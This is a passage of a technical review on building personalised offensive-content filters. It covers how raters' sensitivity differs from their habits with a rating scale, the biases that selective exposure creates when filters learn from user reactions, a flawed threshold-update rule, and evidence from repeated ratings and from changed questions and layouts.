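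*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) models each rating in two steps. One function turns an item's severity into the severity a particular rater perceives, and another turns perceived severity into the chance of each score. Only the score is observable, so a change in one function can offset a change in the other. For example, a person who perceives every comment as half a point worse produces the same data as a person who adds half a point when writing down the number.

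Habits that stretch or squeeze the scale are harder to spot than a constant offset. A person of average sensitivity might avoid the ends of the scale, so that each of their ratings is 1 plus half of what other people would give. On comments that average 0.5, this person gives 1.25 and looks sensitive. On comments that average 3.5, they give 2.75 and look tolerant. The system's estimate of their sensitivity therefore depends on which comments it starts with. Kennedy and colleagues reduced this risk by having every rater judge comments from the whole range of severity. Their model still gives each rater only one severity number and assumes that the steps between labels are the same for everyone, so it cannot represent a person who squeezes the scale.

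Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does fit both parts. The method starts from a model's score for an item and estimates each rater's own slope and offset:

rating = slope × model's score + offset + error

It then shrinks each slope and each offset towards the population average. On chatbot answers people had scored from 0 to 100, this lowered the prediction error by 8.6% compared with using one slope and offset for everybody. The offset produced most of the gain. A person's slope and offset are enough to predict the next number they will write. But Raj's offset, like rating severity, combines sensitivity with scale habit, and a filter needs to separate the two.

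Knowing a user's age or education would not help much. Raj compared the fitted values with six characteristics, including age, education and politics. The only reliable link was between gender and the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) also found that differences in how survey respondents use a scale are largely individual.

### What would tell the two apart

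A common correction is to standardise each person's ratings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) did this because its Japanese participants gave higher ratings on average but used the ends of the scale less than the other two groups. Standardising removed these differences and kept the pattern of high and low ratings, which the researchers wanted to compare. In a filter, it would also remove differences in overall sensitivity, because a person who is offended by everything and a person who merely gives high numbers would both end up with a mean of zero.

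Asking people to compare comments has the same drawback. For *Ruddit*, a collection of 6,000 Reddit comments, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers four comments at a time and asked which was the most offensive and which the least. Each answer gives the order of five of the six possible pairs. Workers don't assign numbers, so their habits of using numbers cannot affect the answers. Hada and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that people can say which of two comments is worse even when neither seems very offensive to them. But a hiding threshold depends on how offensive each comment seems, which the comparisons don't record. Ana, Cara and Dan would all rank comments 1 and 4 as more offensive than comment 2, and comment 2 as more offensive than the rest.

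Raj proves more generally that changing a person's slope or offset never changes which of two items scores higher, as long as the slope stays positive. Consistent with this, the model ranked 68.3% of test pairs correctly with or without the individual adjustments. Comparisons can still show topic effects, however. If Ana consistently ranks attacks on religious groups above insults that other people find equally bad, her rankings reveal something about her reaction to that topic, but not whether she wants either kind of content hidden.

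Asking "Would you hide this?" measures the threshold directly. Ana and Cara would hide comments 1 and 4 and keep comment 2, which puts both their thresholds between 1.2 and 1.8 on the scale of other people's average ratings. Dan's answers show that his is above 2.0. But a yes doesn't show whether the comment was slightly or far over the threshold, and people tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposes. Ana's two yes answers may also still reflect the topic. If comments 1 and 4 are the ones about religion, her threshold for other subjects could be well above 1.8.

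Anchor items are shared items that show how each person uses the scale. The best-known version comes from *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), a paper on comparing survey answers from people with very different standards. It quotes the economist Amartya Sen's example of Kerala, which has the longest life expectancy of any Indian state and also the highest rate of self-reported illness. In the paper's method, respondents rate themselves and then, on the same scale, several people in short invented stories. Because every respondent reads the same stories, differences in their ratings of the characters show differences in how they use the scale.

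A filter could copy this by asking users to rate described reactions. It could tell them that Maria reads a comment, rolls her eyes and scrolls on, while Tom stays angry about it all evening, and then ask how offensive each of them found it. Ana answers 2 for Maria and 3 for Tom, Cara answers 1 and 2, and Dan answers 3 and 4. Ana's rating of 3 for comment 1 and Cara's rating of 2 then both mean "as offensive as Tom found it", while Dan's 3 means "as offensive as Maria found it". The filter can now distinguish Dan from Ana, although both gave a 3, without asking anyone about hiding.

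Using offensive comments as anchors doesn't separate scale habits from sensitivity. King and colleagues assume that everyone perceives an anchor in the same way, apart from random error. But if Ana rates an anchor comment one point higher than other people do, she may habitually give high numbers or she may find the comment worse. Subtracting that point from all her ratings would erase any real sensitivity. The shared comments of Kennedy and colleagues therefore allow a fair comparison of how severely people rate, but they don't show how much of that severity comes from habit and how much from sensitivity.

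Even well-written stories depend on a second assumption, that people use the scale the same way for the characters as for themselves. *Slipping anchor?* tested both assumptions on older people's ratings of their mobility and mental functioning in an English survey. In both areas, the perceived distance between stories varied with the raters' characteristics, so the stories did not mean the same to everyone. A strict test also rejected consistent use of the scale in both areas, though a weaker test did not reject it for mental functioning. Offensiveness ratings may meet these assumptions better or worse than health ratings do. King and colleagues usually use five to seven stories, which is more than a new user will want to read before seeing a feed.

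Ordinary users rarely give ratings, so how they use a rating scale matters less than how readily they click. Two users can have the same threshold for offense even if one hides posts at the slightest irritation and the other never opens the menu to hide one.

### Reacting only to what is there

Selective exposure means that people can rate only what they were shown, so their ratings are not a fair sample. Statisticians call ratings "missing at random" if, given what the system has recorded, the chance that a rating is missing does not depend on what it would have been. If the chance does depend on that, the ratings are "missing not at random", and collecting more of them in the same way does not remove the bias.

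Imagine that Ana reads 1,000 posts in a hostile forum, where a rating button is available but optional.

| Rating that Ana would give | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 600 | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Chance that she bothers to rate | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Ratings recorded | 6 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Ana's true average over all the posts is 0.7, but her recorded ratings average 2.5 because she mostly uses the button when something upsets her. If a filter then hides everything she would rate 2 or higher, only 16 ratings remain, and they average 0.63. Her record makes her look easily offended before the filter and calm after it, even though she has not changed.

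If the percentages in the third row were known, the system could correct the first bias by counting each recorded rating several times to represent the missing ones. Each 0 would count 100 times and each 2 four times, which would restore the average of 0.7. Kennedy and colleagues heavily oversampled hateful comments for their dataset but gave every comment some chance of selection, so that reweighting could recover the original mix. Reweighting cannot correct for the filter, because the 200 hidden posts have no chance of being rated and no recorded rating can represent them.

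A hiding filter also learns much faster from hiding too little than from hiding too much. Suppose Ana's threshold is 1.6 and the filter's cut-off is 2.2. She will see posts between 1.6 and 2.2 and hide them, and the system can lower the cut-off. If the cut-off is 1.0 instead, the filter hides the posts between 1.0 and 1.6, and Ana never gets a chance to keep them. The system records only that she keeps everything up to 1.0, just as it would if her threshold were 1.0. An accidental click can therefore lower the cut-off, and nothing in the later record will raise it again.

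In learning theory this situation is called apple tasting. A learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple, and finds out whether it was rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of spam filtering, where users often don't check the emails that a filter marks as spam. The paper calculates how many mistakes a learner must expect in the worst case, even when people's answers contain no errors. Two of its cases apply easily to reading habits.

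If a reader objects to exactly one of an unlimited number of kinds of post, a filter can show everything until the reader hides that kind, so it makes one mistake. If a reader wants to see exactly one kind, that preference is also easy to learn with feedback on every post, because the filter can hide everything until it is told about its one mistake. Without feedback on hidden posts, however, the filter has to keep trying posts that the reader will probably dislike, and the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of posts. One-sided feedback is therefore least harmful for tolerant readers and most harmful for readers who want a lot hidden.

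*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) reports that one-sided feedback can severely impair learners that update only after a mistake. If such a learner wrongly hides a post, the user never sees the post and so can't correct the mistake.

The filter can get this evidence by occasionally showing something it would normally hide. In the forum example, showing 5% of the 200 hidden posts would mean showing Ana ten posts. She would rate about six of them 2, three of them 3 and one of them 4. If she wants only posts rated 3 and above hidden, the six milder posts could reveal that the filter is too strict, but the other four would expose her to what she wanted to avoid. If she didn't react to a post, it would also be hard to tell whether she tolerated it or never read it.

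Paid ratings contain little bias from selective exposure because researchers choose the comments and raters have to answer. Testing an updating rule on these ratings can therefore make it look safer than it would be in a live filter.

### An update rule that blames the wrong dimension

A recent system shows how topic and exposure can together distort a user's profile. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that stores a separate threshold for each of ten dimensions, including insult, violence and dehumanisation. Language models score every post on these dimensions and combine their assessments into a decision. The thresholds start at the population medians and change each time the user reacts.

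As the paper sets it out, the update begins by counting the items that the user has judged, n. It computes a confidence of n / 100, up to a maximum of 1, and then a learning rate:

α = 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − confidence)

If the user flags the post, the system goes through the ten dimensions and changes every threshold that is higher than the post's score:

new threshold = (1 − α) × old threshold + α × score

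If the user does not flag the post, the system uses the same formula to raise thresholds, but only where the score is more than 0.1 above the threshold.

Suppose Ana's thresholds for violence and insult both start at 0.5, and the first post she flags scores 0.9 for violence and 0.1 for insult. Confidence is 0.01, so α is 0.298. The violence score is already above its threshold, so the violence threshold stays at 0.5. The insult score is below its threshold, so the insult threshold drops to 0.702 × 0.5 + 0.298 × 0.1 = 0.38. Ana objected to violence, but the system now treats her as more sensitive to insults. The table shows how the thresholds change if she flags more posts with the same scores.

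| Flags | α | Violence threshold | Insult threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.298 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.294 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.292 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.290 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

A sixth flag lowers the insult threshold to just below 0.15, the level the system describes to its language models as "extremely sensitive". With further flags, the threshold would approach 0.1, the insult score of the violent posts, regardless of what Ana thinks of insults. Her threshold falls in the same way on any other dimension where these posts score below it.

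The mistake is treating a flag as evidence about every dimension. A flag implies only that something in the post was too much for the user. If the violence score is already above the violence threshold, that explains the flag, and no threshold needs to change. A more cautious rule would lower a threshold only when no score exceeded its threshold, starting with the dimension whose score came closest to its threshold.

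Selective exposure makes the error hard to undo. With the insult threshold at 0.17, a single unflagged post that scored 0.6 for insult would raise the threshold to 0.29. But the low threshold makes the filter more likely to hide such a post, and Ana can't show that she tolerates a post she never sees. The margin of 0.1 adds to the imbalance, because a flag lowers a threshold however small the gap, while a tolerated post raises it only if the gap exceeds the margin.

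The profile also gives each dimension a weight, which is meant to show how much that dimension matters to the user. The weight is calculated from the standard deviation of the scores of all the posts the user has seen, without using the user's reactions, so two people who saw the same posts and reacted in opposite ways would get the same weights. If half the posts in a feed score 0.1 for violence and half score 0.9, violence gets a weight of 0.4. Once the filter hides all the violent posts, new posts no longer vary in violence and the weight declines, even though violence may be what the user wants to avoid.

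Gajewska and colleagues report that their system predicts paid raters' held-out judgments better than a single shared filter does. This does not show that the thresholds describe the person, because the language models also use the text of each post and the whole profile, so the system could predict well even with misplaced thresholds. The confidence score does not show it either, since it reaches its maximum after 100 items even if nearly all of them were harmless.

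## Evidence from statistical analyses of existing ratings

The worked examples so far have assumed values for how much people differ in sensitivity and how erratic a single rating is. Researchers can estimate both from large collections of ratings. Measuring Hate Speech is the most useful collection for this because its design makes raters comparable.

### The model behind Measuring Hate Speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, write the many-facet Rasch model as

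log(chance of answer k / chance of answer k − 1) = comment score − question difficulty − rater severity − step k

The answers are ordered so that a higher k is more hateful. For example, answer k might be "strongly agree" and answer k − 1 "agree". The comment score measures how hateful the comment is. Question difficulty is how hateful a comment has to be before people choose the more hateful answers, and it ranges from −2.62 for the question about negative sentiment to 3.11 for the one about calls for genocide. The step is the added difficulty of moving from answer k − 1 to answer k.

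Because of the minus sign, a "severe" rater here rarely picks the more hateful answer, as in Sachdeva and Boudol. Kennedy and colleagues describe severity as how "aggressively or loosely" a person interprets the questions, which could suggest either direction. The figures below have the opposite sign, to match rating severity, so a positive value means the person picks the more hateful answers more readily than average.

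Kennedy and colleagues give an example of biased speech with a comment score of 0.90. The yes-or-no question on whether a comment is hate speech has a difficulty of 0.86, so an average rater would have a 51% probability of saying yes. The probability is 74% for a rater with a severity of +1 and 28% for one with a severity of −1.

The steps between answers provide some evidence about how people use rating scales. If people use a scale consistently, each step is harder than the one before. This pattern did not hold for several questions, so the researchers merged answers until it did. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, the five answers to the genocide question were reduced to two, as were those to the questions on violence and dehumanisation. A system that gives much weight to the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" may be fitting noise.

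### How much people differ

Kennedy and colleagues report a rater separation reliability of 0.94, which means that 94% of the variance in estimated severities comes from real differences between raters and the rest comes from estimation error. The real differences are therefore about four times as large as the typical error (√(0.94 / 0.06) ≈ 4).

The severities are shown in a histogram without a standard deviation, but the survey's design allows a rough estimate. A typical rater gave about 200 answers, ten on each of the 18 or so comments that mention an identity group and two on each of the others. The typical error in a rater's estimated severity is one divided by the square root of the total information in those answers. If each answer carries between 0.1 and 0.3 units of information, the error is between 0.13 and 0.22, and the standard deviation of severity is between 0.5 and 0.9. With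 a standard deviation of 0.7, a person one standard deviation above average would flag 67% of the comments that an average person flags half the time.

The true spread is probably wider than the estimate. Kennedy and colleagues excluded 31.6% of their raters before the final analysis, mostly because of the quality of their answers. Extreme severity was also a reason for exclusion, so the estimate underrepresents the people whom a single platform-wide standard fits worst.

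Comments differ much more than people do. Kennedy and colleagues' comment scores have a standard deviation of about 2, partly because they oversampled both hateful and supportive comments. On the log-odds scale, the randomness left in a yes-or-no answer has a fixed variance of about 3.29. Together these figures give an approximate split of the variance for hate speech. The second column of the table shows a split based on Chew and colleagues' variance estimates for a different task.

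| Source of variation in a yes-or-no answer | Hate speech (rough estimate) | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Item | about 50% | 17% |
| Person answering | 3% to 10% | 21% |
| Who wrote the label being judged | – | under 1% |
| Particular pairing of writer and judge | – | 4% |
| Everything else | 40% to 44% | 58% |

The worked example with Ana and Ben assumed that sensitivity accounts for a fifth of the variance that remains once the comment is known. The hate speech figures range from 7% to 20%, so if the example is off, it overstates how much a personal profile helps. A graded answer carries more information than a yes or no, though, which would raise the real figure somewhat.

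"Everything else" still includes both stable readings and lapses. Chew and colleagues chose their dataset because it includes the repeated judgments needed to separate the two. For 500 pairs of sentences, four people decided whether one sentence follows from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each answer and explanation made sense, without knowing who had given them.

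The odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. Yet the odds that people rejected their own earlier labels were only 0.68 times as high. This suggests that much of the disagreement on ambiguous items comes from stable differences in interpretation, which a profile could in principle capture. However, the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of labels, which weakens this evidence.

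The 21% for the person is also very uncertain, because it is based on four people. Even if their strictness had been measured perfectly, the 95% interval for the variance in strictness would run from about 0.4 to 16, around an estimate of 1.16. Judging whether one sentence follows from another also differs from judging whether a sentence is offensive. The design would be worth repeating with offensive comments and a few hundred raters.

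### Whether higher scores mean worse content

A severity estimate is useful only if a person's ratings rise as content gets worse. Mishra and colleagues call this responsiveness to severity and measure it against a yes-or-no reference, such as a verdict from trained experts or from the other raters. They use two measures because a person can use the scale oddly and still separate harmful from harmless content well.

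Weighted recall area measures discrimination, as the chance that the person scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as failures. Monotonic precision area measures ordering. For each score, it takes the share of items with that score that are harmful according to the reference, then adds up how much this share rises from lower scores to higher ones, with a deduction wherever it falls. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

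Suppose that Eva and Finn each rate 50 harmless and 50 harmful items. Eva uses the whole scale and Finn uses only the ends.

| Score given | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, harmless items | 20 | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Eva, harmful items | 1 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Finn, harmless items | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Finn, harmful items | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45 |

Eva and Finn have almost the same discrimination, 0.83 and 0.81, but Eva's ordering is 0.80 and Finn's is 0.13. Finn's ratings are therefore about as useful as Eva's for a filter that can only show or hide items, but much less useful for one that depends on how bad he finds them.

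A scale habit can lower either measure, so the two don't fully separate scale habit from reaction. Finn's low ordering score could mean that he avoids the middle of the scale or that he sees only two kinds of content. In Mishra and colleagues' simulations, raters who shifted many of their scores downwards kept nearly the same ordering but lost discrimination, because harmful and harmless items more often got the same score.

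Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to AI-generated images, rated from 0 to 4 for harm, and to the Kumar comments. They report results for demographic groups, using each group's most common score for an item, so they don't count how many individuals discriminate well or badly between items. That count would be unreliable for the Kumar data anyway, because each person's 20 ratings, spread over five scores, leave only about four items per score.

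Kennedy and colleagues come closest to counting individuals. They removed 24% of their raters, either because their answers were much more or much less random than the Rasch model predicts, or because they reported an identity group in fewer than 20% of comments. Some of these raters were probably rushing, since a rater who reported no identity group could skip most of the questions.

For the images, discrimination depended more on the subject than on the demographic group. Measured against the experts' verdicts, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.69 across ethnic, age and gender groups for sexual images, but only from 0.50 to 0.55 for violent images and from 0.46 to 0.54 for biased ones. A few ratings of sexual images would therefore give a cleaner signal than the same number of ratings of biased images.

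Scores also depend on the reference used. Groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the experts' verdicts. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd misses harms that these raters notice. A rater with a low score can therefore be entirely consistent by their own standards, and a profile that stores only a level on the crowd's scale will serve that person badly.

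### Severity that depends on the target

The basic Rasch model gives each person one severity for all topics. *Assessing annotator identity sensitivity via item response theory*, a 2022 analysis cited by Sachdeva and Boudol, found that raters label comments differently when the comments target a group they identify with. This is direct evidence of topic effects, but only as a pattern across many raters. Sachdeva and Boudol distinguish 14 targeted groups, and each rater has about 18 relevant comments, so there is little more than one comment per group from which to learn an individual's topic effects.

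Sachdeva and Boudol measured such shifts by adding a term to the equation for each combination of rater and targeted group. They fitted the equation to ratings from nine language models instead of people. Of the 126 terms, 82 differed from zero by more than chance would explain. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' general severity predicts, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

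Many personal filters use a language model to estimate how offensive an item is. On the human scale, all nine models were more severe than the median person. Their severities ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 to 1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, and more capable models tended to be closer to people. If a filter compared Ana's ratings with Llama's instead of other people's, she would look more than one unit more tolerant.

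That offset is the same for every user, so a service can subtract it. The shifts for particular targets are harder to correct. If a model overstates how hateful comments about Muslims are, a user who reads many such comments and keeps them will look more tolerant than a user with the same reactions who reads comments about something else.

### Disagreement that no group explains

Mishra and colleagues' agreement figures for the image ratings suggest that sensitivity does not closely follow age, ethnicity or gender, so a service could not learn much of a user's profile from a sign-up form. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, white raters agreed with one another at 0.27 and with everyone else at 0.25. The pattern was similar for raters of roughly the same age, and the oldest group agreed slightly better with outsiders than among themselves.

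*Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) looks specifically at polarization, where an item's ratings form two or more separate clusters. Its measure is the largest rise in bar height when moving away from the tallest bar in a histogram of the ratings, divided by the height of the tallest bar. The measure is 0 for a single peak and 1 for two equal peaks with a gap between them.

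Raters can disagree without being polarized. The Twitter reply about "a weirdo making memes" got ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3. Its polarization is 0 because the number of raters at each score never rises moving down from the peak at 3. Ratings of 0, 0, 1, 3 and 3 would have a polarization of 1.

To find out whether a characteristic such as gender explains the polarization, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos split each item's raters at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones. They then compare the polarization inside each real group with the average inside the random groups:

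attribution = (polarization in the group − polarization in random groups) / (1 − polarization in random groups)

A value near 0 means the real group is about as divided as a random selection of raters. In the larger DICES set, where each conversation has about 70 ratings, the statistically significant values for age, education, gender and race all lie between −0.13 and 0.09. Some values in the Kumar data are larger, such as 0.53 for transgender raters, but that one is based on only 31 cases.

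Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report what they call inherent polarization, which no possible division of the raters into groups can explain. They find it in the Kumar comments and in a smaller toxicity dataset, both with about five ratings per comment, but not in DICES. This polarization could reflect purely personal sensitivities that only individual profiles could capture, but it does not by itself establish them.

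Small samples could produce much of the same pattern, however. If five people chose scores from 0 to 4 at random, about 65% of the histograms would show some polarization by this measure. Accidental peaks shrink as ratings accumulate, which may be why DICES doesn't show the effect, though DICES also offers only three answers. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos list chance among the possible causes and find that estimates become more reliable up to about 20 ratings per item. The Kumar data therefore don't show how much of the unexplained polarization is personal and how much is noise.

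### One person's severity from 20 ratings

Errors in estimates of individual severity largely cancel out in a comparison of thousands of raters, but they remain in any one person's profile. Suppose that severity has a standard deviation of 0.7 and that someone answers one yes-or-no question about each of 20 comments. If each answer provides 0.2 units of information, the typical error is 0.5. Even if the person's estimated severity is exactly average, the 95% range for their real severity runs from −0.8 to +0.8. They might flag anywhere from 31% to 69% of the comments that an average person flags half the time.

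Asking ten questions about each of 26 comments narrows that range to between 42% and 58%, if the reported reliability of 0.94 is right. That figure is probably too high, because the model treats the ten answers about a comment as independent evidence when they overlap heavily. Answers on insult and respect correlate at 0.89, and answers on violence and genocide at 0.93. If ten answers were worth only three independent ones, the reliability would be about 0.80 and the range 35% to 65%. Kennedy and colleagues say that a model allowing for this overlap would estimate the reliability more accurately.

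Even an exact measure of a rater's severity would be an imperfect guide to their sensitivity. Severity also reflects how the rater habitually uses the scale, and most of the ten questions ask what a comment does to a group, such as whether it insults or dehumanises them. A person can recognise an insult without being offended by it, so raters who give identical answers may still want different things hidden.

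The survey also underlined known slurs and explained in a note which group each might target, so that people's answers would depend less on whether they already knew the slurs. In an ordinary feed, a reader who doesn't know a coded slur will scroll past it, and a system that learns from behaviour will record this as tolerance.

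## Evidence from repeated ratings and changed questions

Any rating partly reflects the rater's inconsistency, which no profile can predict. Researchers can measure this inconsistency only by asking the same person to rate the same comment again, and few do. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched a library of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves, only one of which was about abusive language.

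### The same texts two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran such a test. They took 50 texts whose original raters had often disagreed and had US crowd workers label each one "offensive" or "not offensive", then label them all again two weeks later. They did the same for three other language tasks, with 50 texts each. Thirty people started, and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

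When people rated the same items again, they gave the same offence label 74.4% of the time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had earlier found almost the same figure, 74.5%, for hate speech labels after a similar interval. People were about as consistent on other tasks, repeating 69.2% of their labels when judging whether a text was positive or negative and 72.6% when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

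People changed their labels much more often on some texts than on others, but overall consistency differed little from person to person. Over all four tasks, the most consistent person repeated 81.5% of their labels and the least consistent 67.5%. The standard deviation across people was 4.3 percentage points, and with 200 texts each, chance alone would produce about 3. These workers all had perfect approval records, so ordinary users may vary more.

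Two different people gave the same offence label 68.3% of the time, so a worker's answer from two weeks earlier matched their current answer only 6 percentage points more often than a stranger's answer did.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much disagreement is lasting. Labels from two different people differed on 31.7% of the texts, and repeated labels from the same person differed on 25.6%. For yes-or-no labels, both rates are twice a variance, so their ratio, 0.81, is the share of the variation in a text's labels that comes from inconsistency. The other 19% comes from stable differences between people, including general sensitivity, topic effects and reactions to particular texts, and is the most a profile could capture. This is slightly less than the share due to general sensitivity alone in the worked example, but the estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only 16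 people and deliberately contested texts.

### How inconsistency caps accuracy

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged a comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Suppose that each of Ana's answers has a probability p of differing from her primary label. Two of her answers disagree when exactly one of them differs from it, which happens with probability

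r = 2p(1 − p)

Repeated ratings reveal r, and solving for p gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

With r = 0.256, p is 0.15, so a system that knew Ana's primary label for every text would still match only 85% of her answers.

The 85% figure is the top of the range because it assumes she is equally inconsistent about every text. If she were certain about 49% of the texts and in effect tossed a coin for the other 51%, she would also change 25.6% of her labels, but no system could match more than 74.4% of them. The same reasoning gives a range for a system that predicts her labels only from what most people think.

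| Basis for predicting a person's offence label | Labels matched |
|---|---|
| One other person's label | 68% |
| The majority label in a very large group | 68% to 80% |
| The person's own label from two weeks earlier | 74% |
| The person's own primary label | 74% to 85% |

Inconsistent ratings also make the difference between a good system and a mediocre one look smaller. With p = 0.15, a system that gets 90% of Ana's primary labels right matches 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of her held-out ratings. A system that gets 80% right matches 71%, so a 10-point difference in accuracy on her primary labels appears as a 7-point difference on her held-out ratings.

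### Scoring a classifier against stable labels

Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how well toxicity classifiers perform when each person's primary label counts as correct for that person. They used a Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million comments, most with four to ten raters each, which happened to include 100,696 repeated ratings. Few comments had enough repeats for a separate estimate, so the team grouped comments by the share of raters who called them toxic. In the group where this share was 55% to 60%, people changed 29.1% of their labels, which gives a p of 0.176.

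The next step corrects the votes. If a share s of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the expected share of toxic votes is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, so

s = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, s is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) = 0.65. This corrects for inconsistency, which shifts votes towards an even split. Finally, the team drew ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and scored classifiers against those labels. The table shows the results for a popular classifier from a public competition and for a hypothetical one that always gives the majority verdict.

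| Classifier | Labels that count as correct | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Majority | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real | Individual, corrected | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Perfect majority | Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect majority | Individual, as given | 0.697 | 0.710 | 0.413 |
| Perfect majority | Individual, corrected | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

(The paper's headline figure, a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, compares the best published model's ordinary score with the corrected score of the imaginary classifier.)

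Correcting for raters' inconsistency raises the imaginary classifier's AUC only from 0.697 to 0.734, so most of its shortfall comes from people who consistently disagree with the majority. With a recall of 0.494, a filter that followed the majority perfectly would miss about half the cases in which an individual's primary label is "toxic", and a personal filter could catch those cases.

This is more encouraging for personalisation than the two-week study. For comments with 55% to 60% toxic votes, two people would differ about 49% of the time, and one person changed 29% of their labels, so about 40% of the variation was stable, compared with 19% in the two-week study. The interval between ratings may explain part of the gap, because crowdsourcing projects often repeat questions as attention checks, perhaps soon enough for people to remember their answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two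 studies of other language tasks in which consistency fell as the interval grew, one covering minutes to days and the other a week to a month. Studies with long intervals are the better guide for a profile that a service will use for months.

Gordon and colleagues checked their method on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The estimated p of 0.112 was close to the observed 0.101. But the correction moved the imaginary classifier's accuracy only 27% of the way from its uncorrected value to the one based on those primary labels. The method can also remove a real minority view. If fewer people dissent than p would predict, it treats all their answers as mistakes, including those of someone like Ben, who would give the same answer every time.

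For datasets without repeats, the team fits a matrix factorization model and counts whatever it fails to predict as inconsistency. For web pages rated for adult content, repeated ratings gave an inconsistency (p) of 0.054, while the factor model gave 0.226. The factor model learns from patterns that people share, so this method counts a stable reaction peculiar to one person as inconsistency.

### Asking a different question

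A person's answer also depends on what the researcher asks. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 56 people 20 German tweets from the time of the European refugee crisis. Above every tweet, 25 randomly chosen participants saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct, while the other 31 saw no definition.

| | With definition | Without definition |
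|---|---|---|
| "Is it hate speech?" (yes) | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| "Should Twitter ban it?" (yes) | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Offensiveness, 1 to 6 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The definition nearly doubled the share of tweets people would ban, which was the only statistically significant difference. It barely affected how offensive they found the tweets. People who saw the definition gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions only 3.6% of the time, so they probably treated both as questions about Twitter's rule. People who didn't see it would have kept at least 56% of the tweets they called hate speech. A service that wants to learn Ana's own hiding threshold should therefore not show her the platform's policy while she answers.

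Raters agreed little with or without the definition, and Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Ross and colleagues concluded that raters need more detailed instructions. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that detailed criteria raised agreement about toxic language. But the criteria seem to have replaced people's own reactions, since labels made with criteria agreed poorly with labels made without them, even less than the labels made without criteria agreed with one another.

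### Changing the screen

The layout of a rating task affects people's answers even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they judged whether tweets were offensive and whether they were hate speech. All five groups covered the same 3,000 tweets.

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
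|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

People marked the fewest tweets when both questions were on one screen, perhaps because leaving a box unticked is easier than answering "no" to a separate question. If a service used that layout at sign-up but took its population averages from the last layout, an average new user would seem to flag 52% of tweets, compared with 59% for other people. That is a shift of 0.3 in log-odds, while the standard deviation between people is perhaps 0.7 in the Measuring Hate Speech data. Using one layout for everybody removes the average shift, but it would not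 correct for layouts affecting some people more than others. This experiment could not test for such differences because each person saw only one layout.

The size of these effects is hard to predict. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, the share of tweets marked as hate speech rose from 39.3% to 46.6% when the hate speech question came first. In their own experiment, the same change raised the share only from 28.2% to 29.6%.

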